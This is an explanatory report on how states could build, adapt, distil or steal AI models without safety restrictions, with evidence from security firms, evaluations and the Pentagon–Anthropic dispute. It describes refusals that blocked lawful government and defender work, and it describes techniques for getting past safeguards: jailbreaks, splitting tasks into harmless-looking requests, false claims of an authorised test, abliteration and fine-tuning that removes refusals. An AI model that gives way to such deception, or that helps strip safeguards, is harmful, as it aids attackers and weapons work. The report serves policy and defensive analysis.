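# State-linked actors and uncensored AI models: how states could build or adapt AI systems without safety restrictions

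## What is an uncensored AI model, and who counts as a state-linked actor?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text and can then answer questions, write code or, with the right tools attached, carry out tasks on a computer. Most people use these models through a company's website or app. The companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or help breaking into someone else's network, and many also watch for customers who keep asking. An uncensored model does not refuse such requests, either because its makers never trained it to or because someone later removed the refusals. Hobbyists, researchers and criminals all use uncensored models. States are a special case because an army or intelligence service may have the money and staff to build or adapt a capable model of its own, with no outside company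 limiting or seeing what it does.

### Weights, and who holds them

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, often billions of them, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's answers are good enough, and from then on they determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, which means that they don't release the files and customers send requests to machines the companies control. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

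In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe several arrangements between these two. For instance, some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does, without giving them the weights. They also warn against calling every downloadable model "open source". Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models but attaches restrictive licence terms and withholds the training code. Licence terms would probably matter little to an intelligence service, and the weights are the part it would need.

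The most important distinction for safety is whether a developer keeps a model's weights or publishes them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what a developer can do while it keeps the weights: update the filters, cut off a customer, study how people use the model, or shut it down. After publication, it can do none of this to other people's copies. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete a file, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. When Z.ai, a Beijing company, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company acknowledged that it would have no control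 over how people changed or used the model after release.

Developers still have ordinary reasons to publish weights. Researchers can inspect the model, small firms can adapt it cheaply, and hospitals can run it without sending patient records to anyone. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

### Three layers of safeguards

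Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop harmful use, and they operate in different places. Trained refusals are in the model's weights. After its initial training, a model can continue text but has no particular tendency to decline requests, so developers train it further on examples and human ratings until it refuses harmful ones. Filters are separate programs that the developer runs around the model to check each prompt and answer. In account monitoring, staff and software look for patterns across many of a customer's requests, and the company can ban the customer or inform the authorities.

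Someone who downloads a model gets its trained refusals but not the developer's filters. The new owner can choose whether to install other filters, and the developer has no account to monitor. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on rented servers instead of querying Z.ai's service. CAISI left the trained refusals in place, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Another owner could remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model or by "abliterating" it, which means editing it so that it stops refusing.

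Someone who does not hold a model's weights has to rely on a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak does not change the model, and on a closed service the attempt can alert the developer. Staff at the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, tried the same kind of prompt on several companies' models, as they describe in Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max gave them instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and napalm, while OpenAI terminated their accounts after a single such prompt. The testers also got poor safety results on DeepSeek's own website, where the company says it runs a risk control system, so a hosted service gives a developer a chance to catch misuse but does not guarantee that it will.

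A model can also be uncensored for some requests but not others. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's test set, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and stated no malicious purpose. The security firm Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in its simulations, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. An operator who wants exploits may therefore not need to remove any safety restrictions. Defenders build exploits too, and a model that refused all such requests would be of little use to people who repair software, so this is not clearly a failure by the developer.

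The absence of refusals also does not make a model competent. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, explains that a model's capability limits the help it could give, while its guardrails determine how much of that help a user gets. A small uncensored model on a laptop will attempt any question and get many of them wrong. This distinction matters when reading warnings such as The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025), which is mostly about unskilled people gaining abilities that once belonged to states, a separate question from what a state would gain.

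### Political censorship is something else

In judging security risk, "uncensored" means only that a model lacks safety refusals. Chinese models are well known for political censorship, but a model can avoid discussing the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, follow the Communist Party's line on Taiwan, and still help with a network intrusion.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, define political censorship as refusals caused by a question's political sensitivity. In their example, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused a question that was sensitive in China but answered a comparable one about France. They count only outright refusals, but *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models often deflect instead, by pointing the user to official channels or qualifying the answer until little remains. The models deflected in 23%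 of the political answers in Chinese and 2% of those in English.

A model can have strict political censorship but weak safety refusals, or the reverse. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528, under a common jailbreak, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models in the comparison. Because the 94% depends on the jailbreak, it shows that the model's refusals were weak, not that it had none. Three months later CAISI described the same model as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. The method in *Refusal Steering* (2025) reduced political refusals in Chinese models while keeping 99% of safety performance on a standard test of harmful requests. A Chinese model reported as "uncensored" may therefore discuss Tiananmen freely but still refuse to help with a bomb.

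### Four ways to get an unrestricted model

A state can train a model from scratch. This is the most expensive option, since leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but it lets the state make every choice. Models learn to refuse requests in a late stage of training, so a military laboratory can leave that stage out or write its own rules about what the model should refuse and for whom.

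Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper than building one, because another organisation has already paid for the initial training. The state's engineers download the model, remove its refusals if they get in the way, and fine-tune it on material relevant to the task, perhaps intercepted messages or technical manuals. They can only adapt what others have published, and the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. The CNAS (2026) report on the risks of Chinese AI, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes the Chinese party-state's direct use of AI systems from the spread of those systems abroad through open-weight release. Russian and Iranian agencies can download the same open-weight models that Chinese agencies can.

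Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Engineers send the stronger model a large number of prompts and train the new model on the answers. If the stronger model is closed, they need accounts with its developer, and the volume of requests may attract attention. The resulting model belongs entirely to them and does not necessarily inherit the stronger model's restrictions. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps. This example concerns political censorship, and whether safety refusals disappear as easily probably depends on which answers the engineers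 keep.

The last route is to steal a closed model's weights, which would give a state one of the most capable models without the filters and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The lack of a public case is fairly weak evidence that no theft has happened, since a successful thief would keep quiet and the victim might never notice. States can also combine these routes, for example by fine-tuning a downloaded model on answers collected from a closed one.

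All four leave the state holding the model's weights, which it doesn't get by misusing a closed model through the developer's service. A hacker who opens a ChatGPT or Claude account under a false name has to get past the model's refusals and filters each time, and can suddenly lose access. The developer also has a record of what happened. Anthropic could report that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and could ban the accounts, partly because the model runs on a system that Anthropic oversees, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

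Public evidence is skewed toward misuse of closed services, because their operators can see it and report it. Outsiders learn about a model running inside a ministry only if its users publish something, leak something or leave traces on a victim's machines. The number of known incidents is therefore weak evidence of which kind of model states prefer.

### State-linked actors

The clearest state-linked actors are armed forces, intelligence services and police. Military universities and research institutes also count, and their staff often publish papers that reveal more than the services do. So do contractors that build software or break into networks for a government client. Some hacking groups are intelligence service units known by names that security companies gave them, while others are firms or criminals who sometimes work for the state.

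Private laboratories are the hardest to classify. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese company may have little room to refuse a request. But the law isn't evidence that the authorities asked a particular company for a particular thing. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, and it releases its model weights publicly. If exposure to the 2017 law were enough to make Z.ai state-linked, nearly every Chinese laboratory would be too, and the term would stop being useful. A contract, a procurement notice, a jointly written paper or an indictment would be firmer evidence of a state link.

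These actors also vary widely in capability. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing them: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A contractor with a few dozen employees and a national weapons programme are both "state-linked", but they would differ greatly on most of these attributes. Anthropic drew a similar distinction in February 2026, when it said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

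Proving a link to a state is difficult even when the technical facts are clear. An open-weight model running offline sends nothing back to its developer, and students and intelligence agencies can use the same file. A university team may take military money for one project and civilian money for another. Governments deny operations, and the companies and agencies that attribute them often withhold their best evidence. A military paper that names a model is better evidence than most, but it may show only that researchers ran an experiment.

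The phrase "bad-actor state" expresses a political judgement. Most of the literature applies it, or a similar term such as "adversary", to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which reflects the foreign policy of the United States and its allies. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", although DeepSeek is a company and anyone can download its models. Other governments can follow the same four routes, but these four countries are the ones researchers have studied, China far more closely than the other three.

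## Why would a state want a model without safety restrictions?

Opening an account with an American AI company is far easier than building or adapting a model, so a state needs a reason to do the latter. Officials and analysts have offered several, some more convincing than others. A few explain only why a state would want a model it can run itself, not why it would want one without safety restrictions.

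### Refusals get in the way

Much of what an army or intelligence service does would break a commercial AI company's rules. Its hackers want working exploits, its propagandists want posts from fake personas, and its targeting staff may want help choosing what to strike.

The evidence is clearest for hacking. Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, says that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has very weak cyber guardrails. He says in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that they would also like to use Western models, but that getting past the guardrails takes much more effort. TeamT5 also mentions DeepSeek's low running cost, so weak guardrails are only part of the attraction. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed that a hacker can avoid many refusals by not stating a malicious purpose.

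Refusals are probably a smaller obstacle to influence operations. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* reports that groups linked to China have used AI to write comments about Americans' electricity bills, and a model cannot easily distinguish such a request from one made by a customer with a real complaint. A state could plausibly want an unrestricted model for weapons research, but there is little public evidence that refusals have ever delayed a national programme, which would have its own scientists to consult.

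The best-documented complaints about refusals in intelligence work come from the United States. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article, cites a court record of Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. An analyst reading messages about a planned attack has to enter the same words into the model as someone planning one. Refusals can therefore obstruct lawful work as well as crimes, and any government that uses these models for intelligence will face this problem.

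### The developer can see its customers

A state that uses a closed model risks being caught by the model's developer. Anthropic detected, banned and publicised GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for hacking in 2025. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argues that Anthropic could discover and stop the group only because the group used a closed model.

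Some hackers seem to avoid this kind of exposure. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that Google has found China-linked groups installing open-weight models on cloud networks they had broken into, which keeps their prompts away from any commercial service that might monitor them. The victim presumably also pays for the computing.

But a ban is not always a serious loss. LBC describes a hacker who was using an American AI service to steal passwords and switched to a Chinese one when the first stopped working reliably. Researchers could not confidently identify the hacker, so this may not have been a state operation, but a state could do the same.

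How much exposure matters depends on the operation. Lawfare, a national security site, described letting Claude do the hacking as error-prone and noisy, though sometimes successful. It contrasted this with SilkParasite, a group that uses AI to support espionage and regularly changes its servers and encryption material to stay hidden. Developer logs that could link operations together are a bigger risk for a group that hopes to stay in a foreign ministry's network for years than for one that expects defenders to notice it and can tolerate losing an account.

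### Classified data and foreign suppliers

Soldiers and analysts can't paste classified documents into a public chatbot. They need a model that runs on a network cleared for that data, which is simple to set up with an open-weight model.

A state can keep its AI use secret without an uncensored model, or even an open-weight one. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon uses commercial closed models on its classified systems. China's army can't expect such an arrangement with OpenAI, but it can turn to Chinese companies. Iran and North Korea have far weaker domestic industries, so they have a stronger reason to download weights if they want secrecy. Secure networks are also less convenient. One US official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems,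 where they could not build AI agents.

A foreign supplier can also cut a state off. This has already happened to Chinese agencies to some extent, since Anthropic restricts access from China. In June 2026 the Chinese company 360 Security Technology presented a tool for finding software flaws as a counterpart to Mythos, Anthropic's model for that work. The company spoke of "one-sided transparency", meaning that Western tools could expose weaknesses in China's infrastructure while China had nothing comparable. An article on the Russian telecoms site MForum.ru, *Китайцы представили аналоги Mythos от Anthropic* (2026), adds that the United States had already restricted exports of Mythos, and concludes that Russia needs equivalents of its own. 360's chief executive said that combining models with expert databases and automated tools made up for a 20–30% gap in the underlying models' abilities,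 but this is a seller's claim about its own product.

A state that fears being cut off from AI models has good reason to keep its own copy of a model's weights, but this fear is a weak reason to train a model from scratch. The state can keep using any model it has downloaded. It still depends on others to publish newer models, however, and a government that doubts they will continue may decide to pay for its own training.

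### Fewer records for investigators

An AI developer's records can help show who carried out an attack. In September 2026 Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argued that this evidence is being lost as hackers increasingly choose Chinese models because they are cheap and have weaker safeguards. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, he writes, the companies behind these models don't report criminal use. He says attacks that use the models are therefore harder to trace and stop, and their number keeps growing.

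*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) starts with Taiwan, whose security bureau counted 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025. When Lee visited in July, people quoted the 2024 figure without much alarm, and the government was slow to respond. He thinks AI is entering the contest between Washington and Beijing through this gap between the scale of the espionage and the slow response, and he cites three reports from August 2026 as support.

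The Israeli firm Dream described a nearly autonomous intrusion into Taiwanese government systems but could not determine which model had run it. TeamT5 found that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development. Lee considers TeamT5's finding more consequential because it shows how easily AI could change who can see the attacker.

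The third report covers the US Justice Department's seizure of the internet domains behind QScan, a scanning platform built by a contractor whose clients included China's army and Ministry of State Security. The case did not involve AI, but he believes it helps explain the other reports. Human engineers had built tools for large-scale reconnaissance years before AI agents could do the job. But QScan's machines all reported to central domains, which the American authorities could seize. They did so eight years after the group began work.

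Lee's argument covers both hackers who use DeepSeek's own online service and hackers who run a downloaded copy. If they use the online service, records probably exist, but they are in China, where Chinese authorities can easily get them and American investigators can't. If they run a downloaded copy, there are no provider records. A Chinese agency might be content to use the online service. A Russian or Iranian agency would have to trust a Chinese company with its secrets, so it has more reason to run its own copy.

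Investigators have other evidence, however. The security firm CrowdStrike attributed a campaign against more than 200 organisations to Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group, although the attackers' software ran mostly on DeepSeek. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) says the firm recovered transcripts in which the operator gave the AI instructions in Chinese. CrowdStrike could not identify a second model the group used. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes another case, in which researchers found a Chinese operator's entire infrastructure because the operator's AI agent had misconfigured a file server. Nobody has shown that this operator worked for a state.

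Attribution is thus still possible without the developer's help. The greater loss may be early warning and the chance to shut an operation down while it is running. We also can't infer from the successful attributions how many other operations went unnoticed, and CNAS (2026) notes that the US government has no systematic way to identify whether a cyberattack resulted from new AI capabilities.

### Why a state might not bother

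Operators can often deceive the best closed models instead of using an uncensored one, and those closed models are stronger than anything a state could download. Jason Van der Schyff writes in *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), a collection from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that GTG-1002 appears to have split its work into small, harmless-looking requests to avoid showing Claude the whole operation. The attackers in Dream's report told their model that they were carrying out an authorised security test.

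Feike Hacquebord, principal threat researcher at the security company TrendAI, told LBC in October 2026 that state-backed attackers don't need to own the most advanced models to benefit from them, and that "what matters is access." The TrendAI report he was discussing describes Iranian-linked groups using Gemini and ChatGPT, which Iran could not have built. He advises defenders to worry less about which model an attacker uses and more about the speed and scale that AI adds to familiar techniques.

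This is compatible with Lee's view that the choice of model matters a great deal, because Hacquebord is talking about what attackers can do and Lee about who can watch them. A hacker may get equally useful code from ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but only OpenAI is likely to report the account. TrendAI itself recognises the value of control. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, TrendAI notes that Chinese developers increasingly produce capable models that users can run locally, which reduces reliance on foreign services and their restrictions.

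Running a large model also costs money. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model than DeepSeek's, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. But for heavy users, a private copy can be cheaper. Vapor Panda's software processed about 1.4 billion input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) in a single intrusion, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that the group may have saved a lot of money by running models on its own system.

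Finally, a ruling party wants to control its models. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) describes a September 2026 article in which Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, called for more party control of AI and stricter government supervision, partly because fake video and audio could threaten political stability. He also named American models as a new cyber threat. A government with these worries is unlikely to want a model in its own offices that will write anything for anyone. It could still remove the safety refusals for selected units while keeping the political limits.

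However, political limits can make a model perform worse. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) reports CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. A unit that spies on dissidents would regularly mention such subjects in its prompts.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States, like some of its rivals, has objected to a developer's restrictions. For most of 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has been fighting Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude.

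The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and was negotiating with Anthropic over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves, and it worried that AI surveillance would harm civil liberties, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate operations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so the dispute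 was largely about who decides how the model can be used.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the department designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it had normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The department relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a separate court. The two courts reached different conclusions.

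In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under one law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. She thought the department had undercut its claim of a real security concern by continuing to negotiate with Anthropic and seeking its next model after calling the company a threat (The National Law Review, *Anthropic v. DoW*). In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority pointed to restrictions that had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users asked for (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It found that the department reasonably feared people could die if the model refused during an operation. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026) explains that the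 majority read this second law as not requiring the supplier to have hostile intentions. The dissenting judge disagreed.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. That same day Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). The restrictions he described are broader than the two at the centre of the court cases. The government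 still deals with Anthropic on other matters, and on 3 December officials met it and five other companies to discuss a voluntary accord on AI controls (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

After losing Claude, the department turned to other American companies that sell closed models. Michael told Vincent that about 90% of its classified work had moved by 10 September, and he called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. OpenAI, one of the new suppliers, says its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the department has accepted limits close to those it rejected from Anthropic, although the wording and enforcement may differ. The United States can switch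 suppliers in this way because several leading developers are American. China has some of the same choice among domestic developers, while Iran and North Korea have very little.

The table below matches each motive to one of three routes: training a model, adapting an open-weight one, or misusing a closed one. The last two rows give reasons not to use an uncensored model.

| Motive | Route it favours | Why |
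|---|---|---|
| Avoiding refusals | Adaptation | Engineers can remove refusals from a downloaded model, though deceiving a closed one is sometimes enough |
| Avoiding monitoring, bans and publicity | Adaptation | No developer sees the prompts; matters most for operations that must stay hidden |
| Protecting classified data | Adaptation or own training | The model can run on a secure network; a trusted supplier's closed model also works |
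| Avoiding a supplier's cut-off | Adaptation now, own training in the long run | Nobody can recall downloaded weights, but future releases may stop |
| Leaving no provider records | Adaptation or own training | Investigators lose one source of evidence and keep others |
| Getting the strongest abilities quickly | Misuse of a closed model | The state pays nothing for training but risks detection |
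| Keeping the model politically obedient | Own training | The state controls every stage; adapting a domestic model is a cheaper substitute |

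## How well do safeguards hold once a model's weights are public?

Most of a state's motives for running its own model favour adapting an open-weight one. This is useful only if the state's engineers can remove the safeguards they don't want, and they generally can. The safeguards in a published model stop casual users and slow down unskilled ones, but nobody has yet found a way to make them hold against someone with the weights, some expertise and a reason to persist.

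### Why safeguards fail after a download

A model's downloaded weights don't include the developer's filters. Some developers publish filters alongside their models, which helps schools or hospitals that want them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable but note that anyone running the model can trivially disable them.

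A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but they are a superficial change to its behaviour. A model acquires most of its knowledge in its initial training, from trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes later, uses far less material, and mainly changes how the model responds to certain requests. Further training can reverse that change. Casper and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning any model for long enough, on enough data, can undo its safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so an agency that adapts a model to translate intercepted messages might unintentionally remove some of them.

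Researchers have tried to build models that resist this kind of change. One approach, unlearning, is meant to suppress dangerous knowledge in a finished model so that it is hard to restore. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research that reversed such techniques by fine-tuning models on fewer than 100 examples. The update calls technical protections for open-weight models immature, although filtering dangerous material out of the initial training data seems to last longer.

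Removing political censorship is a harmless example of how little retraining may be needed to undo a model's safeguards. Nous Research, a Texas laboratory, retrained one of Alibaba's Qwen models to answer questions that Chinese models usually avoid. According to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*, the laboratory says the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, while the model remained as good at carrying out tasks. The retraining used about 53 million tokens, less than 0.01% of even one trillion. These are the laboratory's own figures, and safety refusals might be harder to remove than political censorship, but developers typically add both late in training.

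Developers also can't withdraw an open-weight model if testers find a fault after its release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Axios reports that Z.ai used its two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3 to strengthen its controls and give selected security partners early access, but users could remove any refusals it added as easily as the model's other refusals.

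The safeguards on closed models can also fail. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time. But these attackers may have to repeat the work for the next request, whereas someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model does so only once and can then share the modified model with any number of colleagues.

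### Removing a refusal does not add an ability

Removing a model's refusals does not add to its knowledge, and modifying a model can have unwanted effects. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A military that wants a dependable tool would have to test for such effects.

Adding an ability is a separate task from removing safeguards, and a larger one. Engineers need examples or practice tasks from the relevant field, a way to judge the model's attempts, and considerably more computing power. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws this way, by having it practise in controlled environments. A state could do the same to a published model using its own material.

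Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make the model by fine-tuning it. Its researchers checked what the model would refuse, and also fine-tuned it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, the two fields where they were most worried about misuse. They then compared the fine-tuned model with other open-weight and closed models.

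Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time, on a test of the practical knowledge and troubleshooting skills that someone might need to make a biological weapon. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both open-weight models, scored about the same. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities to those already available, and it released the model. Since people could already download models with similar scores, the addition was probably small. The scores also come from a written test, and someone who can answer questions about laboratory problems may still fail at the laboratory work itself.

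A test like this models a well-resourced adversary because OpenAI's researchers knew the model better than anyone else and had specialist training systems and plenty of computing power. A criminal with one rented server has none of these advantages, so the result would exaggerate what most people could do with gpt-oss, but it is a better guide to what a national laboratory could do. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, which makes evaluations hard to compare. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, for example, left the trained refusals in place, so they are informative about a casual user but much less so about an intelligence service.

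Even a worst-case test could underestimate what a state could do with a model. A weapons programme may have classified data that OpenAI's researchers could not use, and the same weights will still be available in a few years, when engineers will have better methods. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

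### How models behave as shipped

SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish one of its benchmarks.

This seems to contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. The wording of the tasks probably explains the difference, since CAISI also saw no refusals on its exploit-building tasks, which stated no malicious purpose.

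In CAISI's biology tests, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but far more than the American ones, and in greater detail. CAISI did not grade the answers for accuracy, so we don't know how useful they would have been. Publicly known jailbreaks didn't help the testers much, and often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

For its safeguard tests, CAISI left the filters around Claude and GPT-5.5 switched on, as they would be for the public, and ran GLM-5.2 without filters, as someone with a private copy might. This is a fair way to compare what a misuser would face in practice, but some of the difference between GLM-5.2 and the American models comes from filters rather than training. If someone stole the weights of a Claude model, its trained refusals might hold up less well than these results suggest.

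In 2025, CAISI found much weaker refusals in DeepSeek's models than in American ones. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, had a 94% compliance rate under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports rates of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models on requests involving phishing, malware and other restricted uses. The figures may differ because they cover different requests.

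The four American models in that evaluation included gpt-oss, whose weights are also public. This suggests that the weakness came from DeepSeek's training choices and that a developer can publish a model with reasonably firm refusals. GLM-5.2 also appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested in 2026. Refusals in published models can therefore improve, which would hinder people who only type prompts but do little to stop an agency prepared to retrain the model.

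Strict refusals can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. Its staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the logs, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so the staff used the open-weights model GLM-5.2 instead (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026).

### How common modified models are

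People who don't want to remove the refusals themselves can download a model from someone who already has. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 models in May that had been altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. It also reports that removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier.

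ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that security researchers at malspark found about 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. The tagged models would still be only roughly 0.2% of that total.

Both counts rely on labels that uploaders chose. Uploaders can exaggerate or leave an altered model unlabeled, and several entries may be versions of the same model. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj examined 8,608 repositories and also tested selected modified models on unsafe prompts, including requests for election disinformation and criminal instructions.

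The exact number matters little to a state, which needs only one good model, and a military laboratory that makes its own has no reason to upload it. The growth matters more because it lowers the skill required. A small contractor or hacking group that could not have altered a model in 2024 can now download one that someone else has altered.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* looked at the models people were running. Researchers from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for 293 days, looking for computers with a free program that many people use to run open-weight models. By default the program accepts requests only from the computer it is on, but changing one setting exposes it to the whole internet. The researchers found 175,108 exposed computers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations.

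The study's best-known figure, 7.5%, covers only models whose system prompts (standing instructions for how a model should behave) the researchers could see. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, these were roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and they judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models observed, and the prompts of the other three-quarters are unknown. The figure also doesn't count models with altered weights, or cases where anyone did harm. SentinelLABS separately found at least 201 computers with standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

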